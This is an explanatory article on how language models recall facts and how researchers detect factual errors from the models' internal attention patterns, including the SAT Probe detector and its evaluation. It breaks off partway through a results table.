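# Detecting factual errors from failures in how a language model recalls a subject's attributes

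## What does it mean to detect a factual error from inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and outputs a likely one, here "Rome". Training on very large collections of text stores many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But the model outputs an answer even when it never learned the fact, and it can state a false birthplace as fluently as a true one. Researchers usually call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

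Detecting a factual error from inside a language model means using the numbers the model computed while producing an answer to predict whether the answer is wrong. The detector is a second, much smaller program that scores how likely the answer is to be right, and it is not allowed to look the fact up. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to selective classification, in which a system abstains on the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Researchers use known answers only to build and test the detector. They collect questions they can check against a database such as Wikidata, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, fit the detector on some of them and test it on the rest.

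Some methods look for errors from outside the model, such as by asking it the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree. These methods require extra runs. A detector that reads the model's internals can use the single run that produced the answer, but it needs access to them, so the experiments use models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Mistral. Most of these models are small compared with the strongest systems of 2026.

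Each question is simple, with a subject (Barack Obama), a relation (place of birth) and an attribute that answers it (Honolulu). Yuksekgonul and colleagues generalise this slightly. They treat a question as setting one or more constraints, which are conditions the answer must meet, and call the words that name them constraint tokens. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints. A question about Obama's birthplace has one, and its constraint tokens are the tokens of his name.

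### Three answers to tell apart

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with three prompts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as right. It also completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong, but Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text. It completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The model has learned almost nothing about this person, and Portland is a guess that fits the sentence.

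(The label on the first answer is generous. Obama took his degrees in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and it was law teaching that he did in Chicago. The example still works as a stand-in for a right answer, and the slip shows how easily a strong association passes for a fact.)

A detector that looks for signs that the model used something it had learned about the subject should easily flag "Portland". It may miss the false "Chicago", because the model did use something it had learned about Obama. Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago error associated and the Portland error unassociated.

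### How information moves through the model

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token starts out as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates it. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers. At every position in the text, each layer performs the same addition:

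x(layer) = x(previous layer) + attention output + MLP output

The vector x is the model's running representation of that position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at one position without using any other position. Attention draws on vectors elsewhere in the text. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Only the last position matters here, because the answer appears there.

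Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) base their whole method on this fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In the birthplace prompt, the last position is the word "of", which by itself contains no information about Obama. For the answer to depend on him, attention must bring information there from the tokens of his name, either directly or through the words in between. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "Obama" is the first position where the full name is available. On questions the model answers correctly, Geva and colleagues found that early layers gather information about the subject at that position and later layers carry the requested attribute to the last position.

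### Attention weight and attention contribution

Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side, 32 per layer in Llama-2 7B. A head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The match between the query q at position i and the key k at position j gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

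score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, n)) over all positions n up to i

Here d is the number of entries in the query. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and for each position i they add up to 1. What position i receives from position j is the attention contribution, a vector:

contribution(i, j) = sum over heads of weight(i, j) × (x(j) W_V) W_O

In this formula, x(j) comes from the previous layer, and W_V and W_O are the head's learned value and output matrices. The length of the contribution measures how much the head or layer transferred.

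A high weight can go with a tiny transfer because the transfer also depends on the length of the transformed vector. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.2 moves 0.16 units, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 moves 0.4. High weights with small transfers are common in practice, partly because a head's weights must add up to 1 even when there is no useful information to move. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, an early language model whose heads put large weights on the markers that separate passages. The markers' transformed vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were higher (a rank correlation of −0.69), so little information passed.

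In Llama and similar newer models, the first token of the text often receives the highest attention weight in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that this token's value vector is three to ten times shorter than a typical one.

A contribution's length doesn't fully determine its effect either, because contributions are vectors, and two long ones that point in opposite directions can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply the attention weight by the length of the transformed vector relative to the output and by the cosine of the angle between the two. When they deleted tokens according to various measures of importance, raw attention weight was the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and their own measure was the best.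 The last position can thus attend strongly to Obama without receiving much information about Obama, so it matters which of the two a paper has measured.

### Tools for reading and changing the internals

The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer and passes it through the output layer, as if it came from the final layer, to produce a ranking of words. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 vector at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The ranking is an approximate reading of the vector, because later layers may overwrite a high-ranking word, and information the model uses later may not appear among the top words.

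To find out what information the model uses, we have to interfere with its computation. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity across a window of five or nine neighbouring layers, depending on the model, which makes the attention weights zero. If blocking the path from "Obama" to the last position makes the predicted city much less probable, the prediction depended on that path.

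Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from a different run. Lincroft and colleagues insert the "Tower" vector just described into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that vector, so the lens alone would have been a poor guide to its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can show. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre isolates the landmark, while swapping "the city of" for "the country of" isolates the relation. Inserting a vector from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that vector is enough to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that when researchers disable one attention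 head, others sometimes partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that a component played no role.

Most detectors are probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the model's internal values while leaving the model itself alone. Given a list of values v, a linear probe computes

probability that the answer is right = σ(w · v + b)

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Probing is older than the current models: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its first flowering to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to ask whether a layer's values encoded things like sentence length. An accurate probe shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points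 out that probes can succeed on values with no causal connection to the output. For a detector that is tolerable, since a correlation will do as long as it holds on new questions. It is a poor basis for explaining why an answer went wrong.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of what it is meant to find. It is a separate network that represents a model's internal vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe its training objective as the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Some features respond to recognisable concepts, such as the language of a text. But a feature that predicts something well isn't necessarily one the model relies on,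 and Lamsiyah and colleagues want such features compared with ordinary probes trained on the original vectors.

### Scoring a detector, and the two rivals it must beat

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a detector gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5 on average. A tie counts as half, so a detector that gives every answer the same score also gets 0.5.

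Yuksekgonul and colleagues prefer AUROC because it doesn't require a cut-off between "trust" and "distrust". But it measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so the top-ranked answers can still often be wrong. When they asked Llama-2 7B for the birth years of basketball players, the model was right 18% of the time, and one simple score reached an AUROC of 0.82. Yet 46% of the answers in that score's top fifth were wrong.

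That simple score was confidence, the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer. It needs no probe and comes free with every run. The other cheap rival is the popularity of the subject. Models do better on famous subjects, presumably because the training text mentions them more often, and since outsiders can rarely count those mentions they use a stand-in. Yuksekgonul and colleagues count the site links on a subject's Wikidata page, while Cheang and colleagues take monthly Wikipedia page views. For Llama-2 7B, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report these figures (they had no popularity counts for the last three rows):

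| Question | Answers right | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 18% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 13% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Film's director | 58% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Song's performer | 22% | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Person's mother tongue | 48% | 0.89 | – |
| Organisation's headquarters | 61% | 0.77 | – |
| Person's citizenship | 63% | 0.51 | – |

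Confidence is a strong baseline on most of these questions but useless on citizenship, so a detector's lead over it can depend on which questions the researchers chose. Popularity is a weaker baseline, but it matters because a probe on internal values may only be measuring fame indirectly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a basketball player's popularity from attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three sizes of Llama-2 that they tried. A probe that predicts errors no better than a page-view count has not been shown to detect anything about the particular answer.

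Popularity also depends only on the subject and ignores the question, a limitation that more data can't fix. It usefully gives Brenda Johnston a low score, but it gives the two Obama prompts the same score, so it can't rank the "Chicago" that counts as right above the "Chicago" that is wrong. Confidence can differ between the two prompts, but the link between Obama and Chicago raises the probability of "Chicago" in both.

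## How does a model recall a fact when it answers correctly?

Geva and colleagues developed the standard account of recall by studying two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They took short prompts from the CounterFact dataset, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They then blocked or deleted parts of the computation to find which ones the answer depended on.

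In their account, information about the relation travels to the last position after the model builds up information about the subject and before it transfers the attribute. Later attention heads use the relation information to pick one attribute out of everything the model has gathered about the subject.

### Subject enrichment

Geva and colleagues examined what information about a subject a model had built up by applying the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and looking at the 50 top-ranked words. For Iron Man, the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback". They also measured what share of the 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%,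 well above the share at other positions in the prompt.

A subject's tokens enter the model as vectors that contain little of this information. The average of these vectors gave a share of related words of only 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. To find the source of the rest, the researchers set the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten layers in a row. In GPT-2's early layers, this lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed similar trends.

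The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, so part of the climb could come from the lens becoming more accurate in later layers. Geva and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole trend. The 88% drop is more reliable evidence because it comes from comparing the same layer with and without the early MLP outputs.

A word related to the subject is not always a true attribute of it. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Wrong attributes can therefore enter the subject's representation during enrichment, before later layers select one.

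### Relation and extraction

Attention knockout showed when information reaches the last position. Blocking that position's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation arrived first whether the prompt named the relation before or after the subject. So the last position already holds information about what the question asks for when information about Beats Music arrives.

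Geva and colleagues then tested whether the information arriving from the subject is the answer itself. They applied the logit lens to the output that each attention layer adds at the last position, and checked whether its top word was the word the model finally produced. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the relation words, so extraction depends on both.

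The attention heads also do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. At the layers where attention ranked the correct answer first, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000. A detector therefore can't rely on finding the answer among the top words at the subject's last token, because it is often far down the list even when the model answers correctly.

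Feeding the attention layers an early, barely enriched version of the subject's vectors made extraction up to 50% rarer, so extraction depends partly on that enrichment. But some of the knowledge is in the attention heads. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's, a head's weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

Knockout is also limited because it covers only a few neighbouring layers, and information about the subject may already have moved to the words in between. The 60% therefore measures how much the answer depends on the direct path at that depth, and probably understates how much it depends on the subject.

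### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a much narrower task, naming the sport an athlete plays, so that they could follow it more closely. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

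The first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. This is necessary for most athletes because neither "Tim" nor "Duncan" alone determines a sport. The MLPs in roughly the next five layers then look up the athlete. By layer 6, a linear readout of the vector at the last name token gave the right sport about 90% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three sports. Accuracy hardly improved beyond layer 8.

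Later, in layer 16, one attention head reads most of the information about the sport from the name. The Google DeepMind team replaced all of the model's processing of the name from layer 16 onwards with a linear function built from that head's weights and the output layer. Accuracy on the three sports fell only from 100% to 98%. This directly supports the claim that the attribute is already present at the subject's last token and that attention reads it from there.

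The team also gave the model an athlete's name without a question and could still read the sport from an early layer with little loss of accuracy. Enrichment therefore seems to happen whenever a familiar name appears, regardless of the question. If that holds beyond athletes, researchers could examine how much information a model has gathered about a subject before asking it a question.

Selecting athletes by correct answers can include some whose sport the model only guessed, as the team points out in a footnote. If the model knew nothing about a thousand athletes and picked a sport at random for each, about 333 would be counted as known. The 50% threshold reduces this problem, but it can't remove guesses the model makes with high probability.

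### Summing several contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a more complicated process in the same Pythia model than the one described so far, in which one or a few heads pick out the right attribute. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations, and split each candidate answer's score into the contributions of different components.

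The split is possible because each component adds its output to a running vector and the output layer is close to linear. Leaving out a rescaling step and the vector the position starts with, the score of a word w before softmax is

score(w) ≈ sum over heads and positions j of contribution(j) · u(w) + sum over MLPs of output · u(w)

where u(w) is the output layer's vector for w. The terms with j inside the subject show what the heads took from the subject, and the terms with j inside the relation show what they took from the relation.

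Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject's tokens supply more than ten times as much support for the right answer as the relation's tokens. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and a mixed head falls in between. They admit that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. For the Colosseum prompt, the components look like this (the shares are averages over all prompts and leave out several components that lower the right answer's score):

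| Component | Draws mainly on | Promotes | Share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Italy, Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Italy, Spain, other countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy above all, and other countries | 27% |
| MLPs at the last position | Probably the relation | Countries in general | 30% |

Most of these components could not answer the question alone. "Italy" wins because it is the word on which their contributions coincide.

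The output of subject heads depends little on the question. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. Relation heads promote much the same list of countries or sports whatever the subject.

The balance also varies by relation. Cutting the direct effect of subject heads on the output raised the model's loss (a measure of how little probability it gives the right answer) by 250% on questions about which country a landmark is in, but by only 17% on questions about an athlete's sport. Mixed heads, which also draw on the name, mattered far more for sports, where cutting them raised the loss by 346%. A detector that measures transfer from the subject may therefore need a different threshold for each relation.

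### How the sum can come out wrong

When the model answers correctly, its lower-ranked answers show how the contributions combine. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia ranks France first, followed by Belgium, a country with no special link to the tower, and Paris, which is linked to the tower but isn't a country. For the university where Stephen Hawking was a professor, Cambridge ranks first, followed by Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford.

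A single head can favour a wrong answer. When Chughtai and colleagues applied one of the country heads to the representation of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, "Swedish" and "Sweden" scored higher than "Danish". Another country head, applied to Michael Jordan, produced "Jordan". In a full run, contributions from other components can outweigh such mistakes, but they are not guaranteed to.

Consider "Barack Obama was born in the city of" again, this time with invented scores:

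| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Honolulu | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| president | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| London | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If these were the only candidates, softmax would give "Chicago" a probability of 60% and "Honolulu" 22%. The subject's representation contains the right city, and the relation correctly raises the scores of cities. The answer is wrong because Obama's link to Chicago is strong and Chicago is a city. No contribution in the table distinguishes where Obama was born from where he worked. Mixed heads may supply this information, since they often favour the right answer over others of its type. This explanation of errors is plausible, but Chughtai and colleagues didn't test it, because they studied prompts that the model could answer.

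In a larger model, Pythia 6.9B, they also found a relation head that promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the words of the relation. When they blocked the relation's words from attending to the name, the head stopped favouring the right sport. The information had travelled from the name to the relation's words and from there to the last position. A detector that monitors only the direct path from the subject would miss this indirect route.

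### Correct answers that don't come from recall

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers and treated them all as recall. But a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 GPT-2 prompts and found 510 that the model could probably have answered with such a shortcut. In another check, they flagged 365 prompts whose facts were so obscure that the model had probably never memorised them.

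They then built cleaner sets of predictions. Exact recall means a correct answer about a well-known subject that the model repeats across rephrasings and that no obvious shortcut explains. Guesswork means an answer of the right type that doesn't survive rephrasing. For shortcuts they used invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything, and kept the answers that it repeated anyway. Ordinary sentences from Wikipedia served as a comparison. Repeating the knockout experiment on GPT-2 gave these approximate falls in the probability of the model's answer:

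| Kind of prediction | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Shortcut on an invented name | almost none | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

These results support and refine the account. True recall depends on the subject even more than the original 60% figure suggested, and that figure appears to average recall and guesswork together. The shortcut row matters most for detecting errors. The model gives these answers consistently, so a method that asks the same question several ways would count them as reliable, even though blocking the subject barely affects them.

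This comparison still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because guesses are sometimes right and questions about invented people have no right answer. Saynova and colleagues also report that, within each group, their results changed with the probability of the prediction, so some of the differences may reflect the model's confidence more than the kind of process.

The researchers also used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name with random noise and then restores one clean internal vector at a time to measure how much of the answer's probability returns. For exact recall, restoring the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had by far the largest effect. Guesses and shortcuts showed no such peak. But when the researchers mixed the three kinds in equal parts, the average still showed the peak, even though two thirds of the mixture came from kinds without one.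 So an average over correct answers can hide a large minority, or even a majority, that the model produced differently.

A small network trained on these tracing results told the four kinds of prediction apart 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Tracing takes too many extra runs per prompt to be a practical detector, but the result shows that the model's internals differ enough to tell recall from its substitutes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this mixture of sophisticated mechanisms and shallow shortcuts as typical of language models.

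### Where a fact is and where to change it

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers. They also used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

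Editing success was almost unrelated to the tracing effect. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect there was larger (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason could be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for a fact's location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

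They conclude that tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. In their view, tracing shows which vectors carry information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can override that information. This doesn't undermine a detector, which only reads the vectors, but it does mean that changing the weights at the layer where recall seems to have failed may not repair a wrong answer.

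In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the subject's vector directly from one layer to a later one. In the layers it skipped, they inserted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. In their illustration, the vector can go straight from the input to layer 4, and from there to layer 8.

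For most facts, recall required several layers but not the layers between them. Most facts also had at least one backup set of layers, usually deeper and longer, that could do the same job. An edit may therefore succeed because it interferes with a step that recall depends on, wherever the fact is stored. The backup sets were found by intervening on the model, so they show what it can do more than what it normally does. Still, they make it risky to diagnose a recall failure from a weak signal in a single layer.

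### Does the account hold in newer models?

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the build-up of information about the subject at its last token as the standard account, and treats additive mechanisms as a refinement. Researchers have also found the broad pattern in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

The role of the early MLPs is less certain. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT models and in most Llama models. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers at the subject's last token seemed to matter as much or more.

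Choe and colleagues got conflicting results about the importance of attention. In a small Qwen model, cutting out the most important attention layer reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, while cutting out the most important MLP layer reduced it by 84%. But attention appeared important when they silenced five layers at once. They suggest that information can flow around one blocked attention layer but not around one blocked MLP layer. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the exact roles of attention and MLP layers in Qwen unresolved. A detector that reads the subject's last token can work despite this uncertainty, because the information gathers there in either case.

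*Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes an exception. All the language models it studied used early layers at the subject's tokens and later layers at the last position. LLaVA-type vision models, which add image input to an existing language model, used only the later layers. They couldn't use the early MLPs to recall facts about a subject in a picture, even though the underlying language model could do so when it read the subject's name. Enrichment can therefore fail even when the knowledge is in the parameters.

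### What the account predicts about wrong answers

The early layers can add few attributes to the representation of a subject as unfamiliar as Brenda Johnston. Later heads can then carry little useful information from her name to the last position, so blocking that path should hardly change the answer. The relation still raises the scores of cities, and the model answers with the highest-scoring one, such as "Portland". This account predicts that errors from missing knowledge occur alongside weak transfer of information from the subject.

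Strictly, this is a prediction about attention contribution, since a head can give a token a high attention weight and still transfer little information from it. But the subject's vector also determines its key, so enrichment could raise the weight too. For example, Chughtai and colleagues found that one head that promotes basketball attended strongly to the names of basketball players and less to those of other athletes.

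The difference should be one of degree, because even guesses lost about 40% of their probability when Saynova and colleagues blocked the subject. Weak transfer is also, at best, a sign that the model didn't recall the answer, and it can answer correctly without recall. A blind guess among three sports is right a third of the time, while a blind guess at a birthplace is almost never right. Detectors based on transfer should therefore work best on questions with many possible answers. They may also raise false alarms in larger models, where information about the subject can travel indirectly, through the words of the relation.

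The prediction is very different when the subject's representation is rich but the model retrieves the wrong attribute. For Obama's birthplace, the early layers add plenty of information, the heads carry a lot of it to the last position, and blocking that path should make "Chicago" much less likely, just as it would if "Chicago" were correct. The size of the transfer should look normal. Its direction differs between a run that ends in "Chicago" and one that ends in "Honolulu", but that difference only shows which city the model is about to name.

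## Does weak attention to the subject or constraint predict a wrong answer?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues (ICLR 2024) built an error detector based on the idea that weak transfer of information from the subject accompanies wrong answers. Their SAT Probe measures how strongly the last position attends to the constraint tokens and estimates the probability that the model's next answer will be correct. They tested it on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

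Weak attention is associated with wrong answers. On average, SAT Probe ranks right answers above wrong ones about as well as the model's own confidence does. But that average depends on two relations, citizenship and mother tongue, and it is unclear how many of the errors on these are failures of recall.

### Questions as sets of constraints

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write a question as a list of pairs:

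(C1, V1), (C2, V2), ..., (CK, VK)

Each C is the sequence of tokens that names a constraint. Each V is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the model's answer meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0. Suppose a model has to name a book by Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939. *A Moveable Feast* passes the author verifier but fails the date verifier because it came out in 1964, so it is a factual error.

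The framework suggests another measure of a question's difficulty besides the subject's popularity. The researchers call it constrainedness, and a question is more constrained when fewer answers satisfy it. When they asked Llama-2 for words with a given first and last letter, the model was less accurate for letter pairs that few English words fit. Larger models did better at every level of constrainedness.

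The framework would also fit instructions, since "answer in French" is a condition on the output. But the experiments cover only factual questions and simple word puzzles, and the answer must meet every condition in the question.

### One number per attention head

A constraint usually spans several tokens, so each head has several attention weights from the last position to the constraint. The researchers keep only the largest:

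attention to the constraint = max over constraint tokens c of weight(last position, c)

They treat attention contributions the same way, taking the greatest length among the constraint's tokens.

Measuring attention only at a subject's last token can miss attention to the rest of the name. Earlier work had found that information about a subject gathers at that token, and it usually receives the most attention. But for the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama-2 7B attends very little to "Jr." and mostly to "Oubre". Suppose a head gives the three parts of the name weights of 0.02, 0.11 and 0.01 (these numbers are invented). The last weight alone would suggest that the head gives almost no attention to the player. The average is about 0.05, and the maximum is 0.11.

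Because the score takes the maximum over tokens, a head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens scores half as much as a head that puts it all on one, even if both move the same amount of information.

### Stronger attention goes with right answers

Before training any detector, Yuksekgonul and colleagues plotted the attention contribution from the player's name at every layer for questions about basketball players' birth years. They compared the 25 answers in which the model was most confident with the 25 in which it was least confident. The contributions were much larger in the confident group, where the model was accurate. When they grouped questions by the total contribution across all layers, accuracy rose with the total in all three models.

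This result could have been the opposite. If a model had attended more strongly to a name when it had difficulty retrieving an answer, strong attention would have predicted a wrong answer.

Comparing models of different sizes gave a similar picture. When both models drew relatively heavily on the name, both usually answered correctly, and when both drew little, both usually failed. Where only the larger model drew heavily on it, usually only the larger model was right. ("Relatively" matters here, because the researchers divided each model's totals by its own maximum.)

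Attention to a name also partly tracks how famous the person is. The researchers tested this on 4,022 players with at least 15 site links on Wikidata. They fit a regression on half of the players and used it to predict the popularity of the other half.

These findings are all correlations. The researchers didn't test whether strengthening attention to a name would correct a wrong answer, and they leave that experiment to future work. Attention knockout had shown that correct answers depend on the path from the subject, but more attention wouldn't necessarily repair an error, because an attention head can't extract anything useful from a name that the early layers never enriched.

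### How SAT Probe works

SAT Probe is a linear probe with one input for each attention head in each layer:

probability that the constraint is met = σ(sum over layers and heads of w × attention to the constraint + b)

This makes 1,024 inputs for Llama-2 7B, 1,600 for 13B and 5,120 for 70B. The researchers first rescale each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training questions.

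Suppose a reduced version has only two heads, again with invented numbers. The first head's attention to a player's name is two standard deviations above average, and the second head's is one below. If training has set the weights to 0.8 and 0.5 and the constant to −0.4, the sum is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.7, which gives a probability of σ(0.7), or about 67%.

Some of the datasets contain fewer than a thousand questions, so a probe with thousands of weights could easily fit accidents of the training set. The researchers limit this with L1 regularisation, which adds the size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises:

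cost = sum of |w| + C × sum of prediction errors on the training questions

This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the heads. A smaller C makes the penalty stronger, and the researchers set C to 0.05. For each dataset, they split the questions into training and test sets ten times and averaged the results.

The formula allows negative weights, so strong attention by a particular head can count as a sign of error. A high AUROC therefore shows that the pattern of attention across heads predicts errors, but not that overall attention is lower when the model is wrong. The direct evidence for lower overall attention comes mainly from the birth-year questions.

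SAT Probe also takes its inputs from the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. It estimates whether the model can answer well, without examining the answer itself. Two different answers sampled from the same prompt would therefore get the same score, whereas confidence is measured for a particular answer.

For a question with several constraints, the researchers score each constraint separately and multiply the results. If the probe gives the Hemingway constraint a probability of 0.9 and the date constraint 0.4, the answer gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Multiplying is right only if the two outcomes are independent. If they are linked, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40. With 0.6 for each constraint, the product is also 0.36, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60.

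### The questions

The ten datasets contain 44,233 prompts. Basketball players, football teams and films make up 78% of them.

| Question | Prompts | Source | How answers are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | Wikidata | Exact match |
| Film's director | 12,197 | Wikidata | Exact match |
| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | Wikidata | Exact match |
| Song's performer | 2,813 | Wikidata | Exact match |
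| Person's citizenship | 958 | CounterFact | Exact match |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | CounterFact | Exact match |
| Organisation's headquarters | 756 | CounterFact | Exact match |
| Book by a given author from a given period | 1,492 | Wikidata | Wikidata search |
| Word with given first and last letters | 1,352 | Written by hand | Comparing letters |
| Nobel laureate born in a given city | 1,290 | Opendatasoft | Wikidata search |

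Yuksekgonul and colleagues follow each question in the four large one-constraint datasets with the opening words of a reply, such as "The player was born in", so that the next token should begin the answer. The CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".

Each two-constraint question appears twice, once with each ordering of its constraints. The researchers kept both versions on the same side of the split between training and test questions, so that the probe would not be tested on a reordered version of a question it was trained on. The word puzzles cover all 676 pairs of letters. According to the paper, every pair has at least one correct answer, although it is hard to think of an English word that starts with "v" and ends with "q".

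### Attention against confidence

On one-constraint questions, the AUROCs of SAT Probe and of confidence were as follows, with SAT Probe first in each pair:

| Question | Answers right (7B, 13B, 70B) | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
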